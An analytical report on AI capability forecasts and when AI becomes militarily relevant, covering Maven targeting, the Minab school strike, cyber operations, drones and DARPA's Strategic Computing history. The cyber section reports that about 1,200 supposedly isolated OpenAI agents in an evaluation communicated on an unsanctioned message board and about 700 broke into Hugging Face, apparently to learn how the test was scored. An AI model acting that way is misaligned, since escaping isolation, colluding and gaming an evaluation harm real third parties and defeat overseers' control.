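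An infinite task horizon may be plausible because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job between them, but routinely split a year-long software project into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign pieces to others, and together they could complete a project of any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software.

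The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main result, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the present acceleration to AI.

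Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives several reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument about causes.

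*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows in three steps why a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities improve through better methods and through more training compute. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add up, so call their growth rates a and c. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, growth from methods must rise from a to 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. That factor is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.
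2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the current speed-up in labour is therefore tenfold.

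When asked informally, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about twelvefold. The match with Cotra's figure is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because people judge their own productivity badly and Cotra's figure could easily be too high or too low. Cotra writes that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the assessment strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research. He finds only moderate support for the further conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later, when each new idea has to wait for an experiment. Some methods may also work only in much larger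 models, and AI researchers can't get a larger data centre by reasoning alone. This seems right, and it is the main point on which forecasts for 2028 differ from forecasts for 2040.

Kokotajlo found the new evidence convincing. In November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion would be happening "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This returned his forecast to the scenario's original year, after he had moved away from it for a year and then partly back.

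### What expert panels expect

Surveys give much later dates, though usually for more demanding milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercial system that

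- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation,
- does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The reference human is a top-tenth professional of 2025. The institute reported medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

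The year 2050 is not when the experts think AGI is as likely as not. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. The same experts' 25% and 75% points were 2039 and 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The even-odds year would then be around 2057. (This is approximate, since the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on another.)

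The question also counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists, so the experts were partly forecasting their colleagues' opinions. Expecting 30% of a panel to choose an answer is different from giving that answer a 30% chance of being true. An earlier survey had a similar design. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how the report had framed such a question, and the institute corrected it.

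The panel's forecasts for task horizons are harder to reconcile. Experts expected the 80% task horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so each doubling from 2027 on would have to take at least 2.4 years. Perhaps many experts expect a sharp slowdown, but it seems at least as likely that they answered the two questions without comparing their answers. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and members of the public expected this in 2037.

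The experts also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the median leaves out both kinds of variation.

A forecast can depend as much on the wording of the question as on who answers it. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second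 date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap probably arose because the word "occupation" made people picture particular jobs, such as surgeon, and everything that might keep a human in them.

In a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two estimates are consistent, since a forecaster can expect a long wait and still take an early arrival seriously.

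Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. AI may be catching up in research too. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts at research taste, though these tasks also had verifiable answers.

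### Misses in both directions

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% task horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. Cotra added a few hours in case growth had sped up. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative and made a new guess of over 100 hours.

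Cotra's original forecast was too low mostly because it assumed too slow a growth rate. With METR's 131-day doubling time, a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 becomes about 42 hours by the end of 2026, just above her original range. Starting from 12 hours in February, the same trend gives about 70 hours and the 89-day trend gives more than 150, so her revised guess lies between them. Neither forecast is easy to score, because METR's task set stopped being reliable at 16 hours, which is still inside the range Cotra gave in January. The evidence that the January forecast was too low is the number of long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved and what agents have built outside the benchmark.

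Events overtook the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel even faster. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, almost as high as the experts' median for the end of December and slightly above the public's. In 2025 the median expert on the same panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved 14 years before that deadline. The median expert had thought success by 2040 more likely than not, but is unlikely to have expected it in 2026.

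Other forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments that agents might reach a 50% task horizon of eight hours by August 2025, which had seemed reasonably compelling earlier that year. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than in the past, but without very large jumps. His forecast for 2026 was too low. According to Zvi, he expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9.

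One prominent forecast of fast AI progress is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6% under a more precise definition. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes it as vague and lacking intermediate predictions that anyone could check.

These misses make it risky to correct a forecast by the size of its last error. In 2025, when progress was slower than in their scenario, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their predictions to later dates, and they had to reverse the change within months. If the Pentagon's committee had copied their median once, its plans would depend heavily on the month it did so. The committee would do better to record several forecasts, each with its date and the event it refers to.

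### The dates by planning horizon

The dates below are medians unless the table gives another probability or basis. The extrapolated dates cover both slopes and both starting models. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows development down.

| Planning horizon | Date | Milestone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (to the end of 2028) | 2027 | An intelligence explosion begins | Kokotajlo's view in November 2026, from Mother Jones |
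| | June 2027 to February 2028 | Agents complete month-long software tasks 50% of the time | Extrapolation of METR's trend |
| | March 2028 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | OpenAI's target, from The Indian Express |
| | Mid-2028 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median in spring 2026, from the AI Futures Project |
| | 2028 | Agents complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Superforecasters, from the Forecasting Research Institute |
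| | 20% chance before 2029 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Erdil |
| Middle (2029 to 2031) | April 2028 to December 2029 | Agents complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time | Extrapolation of METR's trend |
| | 60% chance by January 2030 | Automated Coder | Halstead, from the AI Futures Project |
| | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder | Lifland's median in spring 2026, from the AI Futures Project |
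| | 2030 | Agents complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute |
| | By 2030 | AI matches the best human experts in every field | Patel's expectation |
| Far (2032 and later) | 80% chance by January 2035 | Automated Coder | Halstead, from the AI Futures Project |
| | 2040 | Full automation | Erdil |
| | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Superforecasters, from the Forecasting Research Institute |
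| | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | The same milestone | Experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute |

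## What makes an AI capability militarily relevant

An agent that finishes month-long software tasks would probably be useful to armed forces, but knowing when it will arrive doesn't tell anyone when warfare will change. A capability has military relevance when it changes what armed forces can do or must defend against, and that usually happens by degrees. Four grades cover most cases:

- shown on a representative task: the system has done something close to the real job, usually in a test or an exercise;
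- usable under field conditions: ordinary soldiers can rely on it with poor data, bad communications and an enemy trying to fool it;
- fielded at scale: many units use it routinely, with the money and training to keep it going;
- altering outcomes: it changes the course of the fighting, or makes an adversary change its plans.

A system that does well in a test can fail badly in the field. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system for finding targets rated its own confidence at 90% but was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In a GAO survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,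 report shows* (2026) reports. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was deployed. (Finding risks may be a good sign, since a team that reports none may not have looked.)

A forecast has to specify the grade because the probabilities can differ widely between grades. Suppose an analyst gives these invented probabilities for the end of 2030: an 85% chance that a supply agent will have run a brigade's supplies for a month in an exercise, 50% that one could do it in the field, 20% that most brigades will use one, and 10% that such agents will have affected a campaign. If a general asks for the chance that "AI will run logistics by 2030", any of the four would be an honest answer. An official deciding whether to remove the supply staff's seats from a vehicle needs at least the figure for ability in the field, and probably the one for use by most brigades.

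A capability doesn't always reach the grades in order. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets before it had a version that met soldiers' needs. A single cyberattack can alter an outcome without large-scale fielding, and a convincing demonstration can change an adversary's plans before the system works reliably. Forecasters therefore can't assume that "altering outcomes" is always the least likely grade or the last one reached.

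### Maven and targeting

Military use of AI is probably most advanced in intelligence and targeting. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that it also used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made Maven an official programme of record and told all the services to adopt it by September, so it is fielded at scale or very close to it.

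It is harder to establish whether Maven has altered outcomes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. According to Military Times, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time, so some targets may have come from elsewhere. Many were presumably fixed bases that planners could have listed months earlier. Maven probably made more difference to targets that moved or appeared during the campaign. Stanley says Maven cut the coordination of targeting from weeks to hours. He used to lead Project Maven, as ExecutiveGov notes, and now runs the office that supports it, so he is well placed to know but not neutral.

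Maven was useful even though it was less accurate than people. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The current version may be much better. But even at 60% accuracy, a machine that checks 10,000 images in the time an analyst checks 100 will get 6,000 right, compared with the analyst's 84. It will also make 4,000 mistakes, which someone has to catch.

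Agents did only part of this work. Recognising objects and combining data are older techniques, and a language model can rank a list without pursuing a goal over many steps. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when. The Pentagon intends to use more agents. In June, Stanley announced a network of AI agents to bring commanders information faster, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Two months earlier, the military had quietly revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current systems and not the future ones it envisages.

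### The school at Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in all. The building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the base. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

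The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They blamed old intelligence, a hurried timetable and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. They also said that some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information.

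Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools to catch inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed, so such a check was evidently possible. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame, not AI. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a human made the final decision. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which the United States denies.

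Most of these accounts could be true at once. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. A person could have approved that recommendation, which would have relied on a database that other people had failed to update. It is harder to say who should have caught the mistake and how much time they had. In February the Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Working 24 hours straight to check all of the first day's 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent about 14 minutes on each, while one person would have had less than a minute and a half.

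The full inquiry could show how long anyone looked at the site and whether Maven displayed the age of its data. Without those facts, outsiders can tell that the military uses Maven widely, but they can't tell whether its operators know when to distrust it. That knowledge is a large part of what makes a system usable in the field.

### Staff work and logistics

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, opened in December 2025. According to MeriTalk, Stanley said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using it, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users across the department before it opened. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* that about half a million are "power users". Even counting only those users, the Pentagon fielded the platform at scale in less than a year.

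Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. In the Army, an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another agent cut a reporting task for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Agents did much of the work in both cases, but most use of GenAI.mil is probably still one person asking a chatbot for a draft or an answer.

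AI can save time without changing an outcome, since a staff that writes reports faster may simply write more of them. The best evidence that it can do more than save time comes from Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the whole military. Its chief data and AI officer told DefenseScoop that specialists built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the Iran war, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which used to take four or five people hours. The command also used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the campaign.

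About half of the applications were still in use by the autumn. That is a respectable share for software written in a day or two, though nobody outside the command has checked these figures. Assessing airfields could plausibly have changed how quickly supplies reached the Gulf, but showing that it did would require comparing the deliveries with what planners could have managed without the agents.

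Wide use also gives an adversary something new to steal. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gives the example of an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected. If someone asked it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it could list weaknesses that no single document contained, and the Pentagon would have to protect that answer as well as the documents.

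### Cyber operations

Agents have done the largest share of the work in cyber operations, although the most striking case was not military. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

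The break-in goes beyond an ordinary demonstration because the target was a real company. But before an armed force could use such agents, a commander would need to be able to send them against a chosen network at a chosen time and then call them off, and the break-in does not establish that this is possible. Uncontrolled agents are still a problem for defenders, because a break-in by them can do as much damage as one by agents that obey orders, and it may be harder to deter.

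The US Army restricts its own agents much more tightly. Since April, a task force at Army Cyber Command has built agents for jobs such as data engineering and trained them in an isolated environment before letting them onto the Army's part of the Pentagon network. The command has also planned a protection team made up entirely of agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human still safeguards all of their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. That makes them roughly usable under supervision. Eubank says none has strayed so far, which is reassuring but partly due to how little they are allowed to do.

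The Army is preparing for attackers with fewer restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, describing the premise of a new programme, Project Griffin, as "thousands of autonomous attacks" arriving at once. The Army received 108 proposals for agents that would respond without waiting for a person, and it planned to choose two. The prospect of adversaries using such agents has therefore already changed American plans, whether or not any adversary has fielded them at scale.

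Letting an agent respond requires much better evidence than letting it raise an alarm. Pugh says the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. Suppose that means it catches 90% of attacks, that one event in 10,000 on the network is an attack, and that the platform wrongly flags 1% of harmless events (the last two numbers are invented). In a million events, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. An analyst can check these alarms with other tools, but an agent that disconnected every flagged computer would disrupt the network itself, mostly in response to harmless events.

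### Drones and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A human-supervised weapon selects targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

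The directive does not ban any of these, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't have to mean manual control. It also sets something close to a legal test of whether a weapon is usable in the field: it has to work in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts, and it has to stop or ask the operator if it can't stay within the commander's limits. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it has to go through testing again. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover an agent built to attack a network.

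The update President Trump ordered in June was due on September 3, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. Congress may add further requirements. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House's draft of the next defence act would require procedures for identifying which commander or operator authorised, supervised and ended each use of force, and the Senate's would write a much more detailed policy into law.

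The definition is also in dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes extending it from drones and missiles to any software that can select and engage targets by itself. This seems sensible, since a program that directs 1,000 drones matters more than the software on any one of them. With that change, the directive could cover a future version of Maven.

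Drones have changed outcomes. They carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But people still do most of the work. A typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack.

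CSIS is less clear about full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But a few pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The most likely reading is that Russia has used some highly autonomous drones in combat, but that they can't yet perform all of these tasks reliably.

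Usability also depends on the target. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because most are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. A forecast that gives one date for "autonomous weapons" would combine the fairly easy problem of finding exposed targets with the very hard one of finding camouflaged targets.

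Suppliers can also set limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that earlier this year Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

The Pentagon wants to combine its drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. Under a November 30 memo, the department must send the president its choice of commander by January 7, and the command must reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The president can create the command under existing law, but the budget and buying powers planned for it may require congressional action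 (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026).

October 2027 is a target date for a headquarters, which could open on time with mostly remote-controlled drones, so its opening wouldn't show that autonomous weapons had arrived. The command is better evidence that cheap drones have already changed American plans. The United States last created a combatant command in 2019, and the budget for the group that was leading its work on autonomous warfare rose from $225 million to a request of roughly $54 billion.

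### Whether any of this requires AGI

| Function | Highest grade with good public evidence | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Fielded at scale, probably altering outcomes | Older recognition and data software, with a language model ranking targets and people deciding |
| Staff work and logistics | Fielded at scale | People using chatbots, with some agents |
| Cyber attack | Shown, against a real company | Agents |
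| Cyber defence | Usable under close supervision | People and monitoring software, with agents assisting |
| Piloted drones | Altering outcomes | People |
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Shown, perhaps usable against exposed targets | Software on the weapon, within limits people set |

None of these capabilities depended on AGI. Maven influenced a war even though an earlier version was worse than human analysts at recognising objects, and drones transformed another war though people flew most of them. A system with a jagged profile can be decisive in one function and useless in the rest. For example, Harrigan's definition of AGI names six domains, but a model that reached expert level only in cyber offence could still shut down a port.

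The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for their version of AGI, if it arrives this century. A planner who used that date for all military AI would be decades late for targeting and drones, which is a strong reason to forecast each function separately.

CSIS makes a bolder claim, that the first country to build software for coordinating masses of drones will gain an advantage comparable to having the first nuclear weapon. Its own evidence counts against this. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and became a clear advantage, but Russia noticed and is urgently building an equivalent. Good software can help a great deal in a war without staying exclusive for long. (The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, although the advantage lasted longer.)

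Rivals can copy new capabilities quickly, which is the best argument for the opposing view that only broad and highly autonomous systems would change the balance between states. If both sides soon have the same drones, the war becomes deadlier without either side winning it. On this view, a lasting advantage would come from a system that keeps inventing new capabilities faster than a rival can copy them, especially one that automates AI research. Senator Banks asked the Pentagon about speeding up AI research in this way.

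If AI made research ten times as fast, the seven-month lead of American models over Chinese ones would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. China might reach the same point seven months later, but the United States could have many new capabilities in the meantime.

Breadth also matters within a single operation. Maven made it much faster to propose targets, but at Minab the people and databases that should have checked them did not keep up. A system that handled every step well would be much more useful than one that excelled at only one.

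The main weakness in the argument about research is that discoveries still have to be turned into weapons. Major US weapons programmes have taken 11 years on average to deliver a first usable version, and even a superb AI engineer would need factories to build what it designs. The lead would matter soonest in software, especially cyberattacks, and much later for ships and aircraft. Davidson's doubts also apply here, because a shortage of computing power could slow the research itself.

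Even if the opposing view is right, AGI is the wrong threshold, because a system could automate AI research and still fall short of AGI. The committee could add AI research to its list of functions and forecast it separately. The two sides would still disagree about what to do first. Those who expect functions to mature one by one would buy drones and train operators, while those who expect AI research to matter most would put more effort into finding out how fast Chinese laboratories are improving and protecting American models from theft.

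## Why the date of military relevance is hard to forecast

Even a forecast for a single military function has to cover three steps. First, the capability has to exist. Then someone has to adapt it to a military task by connecting it to the right data and hardware and testing it in realistic conditions. Finally, armed forces have to adopt it, which means buying it, training people and changing how units work. Most published AI forecasts cover only the first step.

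### Adding up the three parts

One example is the question of when most brigades will use agents to manage their supplies, which corresponds to the grade "fielded at scale". The ranges here are only illustrative.

| Part | Earliest or shortest | Latest or longest |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 2027 | 2030 |
| Adaptation to military tasks | 6 months | 3 years |
| Adoption by armed forces | 6 months | 8 years |
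| Most brigades use the agents | 2028 | 2041 |

The 13-year span exaggerates the uncertainty, because the date would fall at either end only if all three parts were extreme at once. If each part is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range and the parts are independent, the chance that most brigades use the agents within a year of the earliest date is only about 0.3%. Under these assumptions, there is an 80% chance that the date falls between spring 2031 and autumn 2037.

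The three parts are in fact related. A war would speed up both adaptation and adoption, and a model that programs well could help engineers adapt it. If the three parts were perfectly correlated, the 80% range would widen to between spring 2029 and autumn 2039. But if the capability arrived early, armed forces would have fewer trained people and suitable contracts, so adoption would probably take longer, which would move the date back towards the middle of the range.

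On these numbers, the capability date matters little. If the parts are unrelated, knowing exactly when the capability would exist would narrow the 80% range only from 6.5 years to 6.1, while knowing exactly how long adoption would take would narrow it to about three years. The capability date would matter more if its range ran to 2050, as it does in some expert forecasts of AGI. But for agents that may be only a few years away, the Pentagon would gain more from studying how it adopts technology than from another estimate of METR's trend.

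Some cyber uses involve little of the last two parts. An agent that can break into one company's network needs little adaptation to break into another's, because both run much the same software. A team of ten can use it without building a factory or rewriting a manual. The capability could therefore become relevant to a defender within weeks of existing. Attacks on a warship's control system would take longer, since the attackers would need rare equipment to practise on.

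Office software can spread almost as fast. According to an official quoted in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, 1.5 million people out of a workforce of about 3.5 million were using GenAI.mil by June 2026, half a year after it opened. But it is much easier for a unit to start using a chatbot in a browser than to trust an agent to manage its fuel.

### What Strategic Computing promised and delivered

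The Pentagon has tried to schedule military AI before. In October 1983, its agency for high-risk research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for "machine intelligence". The plan estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The programme lasted ten years and cost about a billion dollars, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. It relied heavily on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists.

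DARPA chose one application for each of three services. It gave dates for the abilities these applications needed, such as vision and speech, rather than for finished weapons.

| Application | What DARPA wanted | A dated objective | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle, for the Army | Travel up to 50 km across country, at speeds up to 60 km/h, and report on targets | Vision good enough for reconnaissance in changing surroundings by fiscal year 1992 | Followed roads at up to 20 km/h and made a short cross-country run; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
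| Pilot's aid, for the Air Force | Monitor the aircraft, suggest tactics and respond to speech | Recognise 200 words from any speaker in severe noise by 1989 | Worked in simulations, but never entered service |
| Battle management, for the Navy | Assess the enemy's intentions, compare options and write the plan | Support planning through conversation with several users by 1993 | Officers were using parts of it by 1987 |

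The vehicle lacked the basic capability. In May 1985 it followed a kilometre of road at a slow walking pace, and it later passed faster and harder tests. But its vision failed easily, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface confused it, as did shadows, asphalt patches and dirt from other vehicles' wheels. Engineers needed different programs for flat ground, hills and curves. In summer 1987 the vehicle found its own way around gullies and bushes, but DARPA cancelled the project the following April.

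The pilot's aid got further, but it failed when the developers tried to adapt it to realistic combat. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts a simulation in March 1988 in which the system took three hours to process a 30-minute flight. Nobody considered this a setback, because the planners expected much faster computers by the early 1990s. The problems in realistic combat were harder, because the system could not recognise some manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. The Air Force had hoped to have it in aircraft within three years, but by about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen.

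The battle management project completed all three parts in about four years. The Navy installed a test version near its Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same live data that headquarters received. Officers tried it and told the developers what to fix. By 1987 the system could do planning work in 90 minutes that used to take 15 hours. The Navy had also helped pay for the project from early on, whereas the Army saw no need for a robotic vehicle and contributed nothing to its early development.

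DARPA forecast the programme's inputs better than its results. Good Science Project judges that computing power grew about as fast as the planners had hoped. But Roland and Shiman call the two most promising technologies, expert systems and vision, the programme's greatest disappointments. Speech recognition, by contrast, met or exceeded its ambitious goals. DART, a program for planning the loading of troops and cargo, was not one of the three original applications, yet it reportedly helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI.

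The vehicle's goal took about 40 years to reach. In October 2025 an Army engineer brigade used a self-driving off-road vehicle in a demonstration of breaching enemy obstacles. The vehicle came from RACER, a programme for off-road autonomy that DARPA (2026) said in January was nearing its end. A sergeant who used the system told Inside Unmanned Systems that it worked very well for what his unit needed (*DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*). The three applications began together, with the same agency and much the same technology, but one took about four years, the vehicle took about 40, and the original pilot's aid never reached its goal.

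Today's models learn from data rather than following hand-written rules, so the technical failures of the 1980s may not recur. But the Army's lack of interest had nothing to do with those rules and could easily happen again.

### Opponents, bad data and broken links

Software benchmarks rarely test a system against an enemy. DARPA's 1983 plan describes an automatic tracking radar that was supposed to cope with any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers took several days to recreate the problem at home, rewrite the software and fly it out.

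A benchmark score from before that battle would have been accurate at the time but would not have predicted how well the radar worked in the battle. The radar's success rate depended on what the enemy had learned about it, so the rate could fall overnight without any change to the radar. An agent that takes instructions in plain English might adapt to a new trick within minutes, but the enemy could also use agents to look for the next one.

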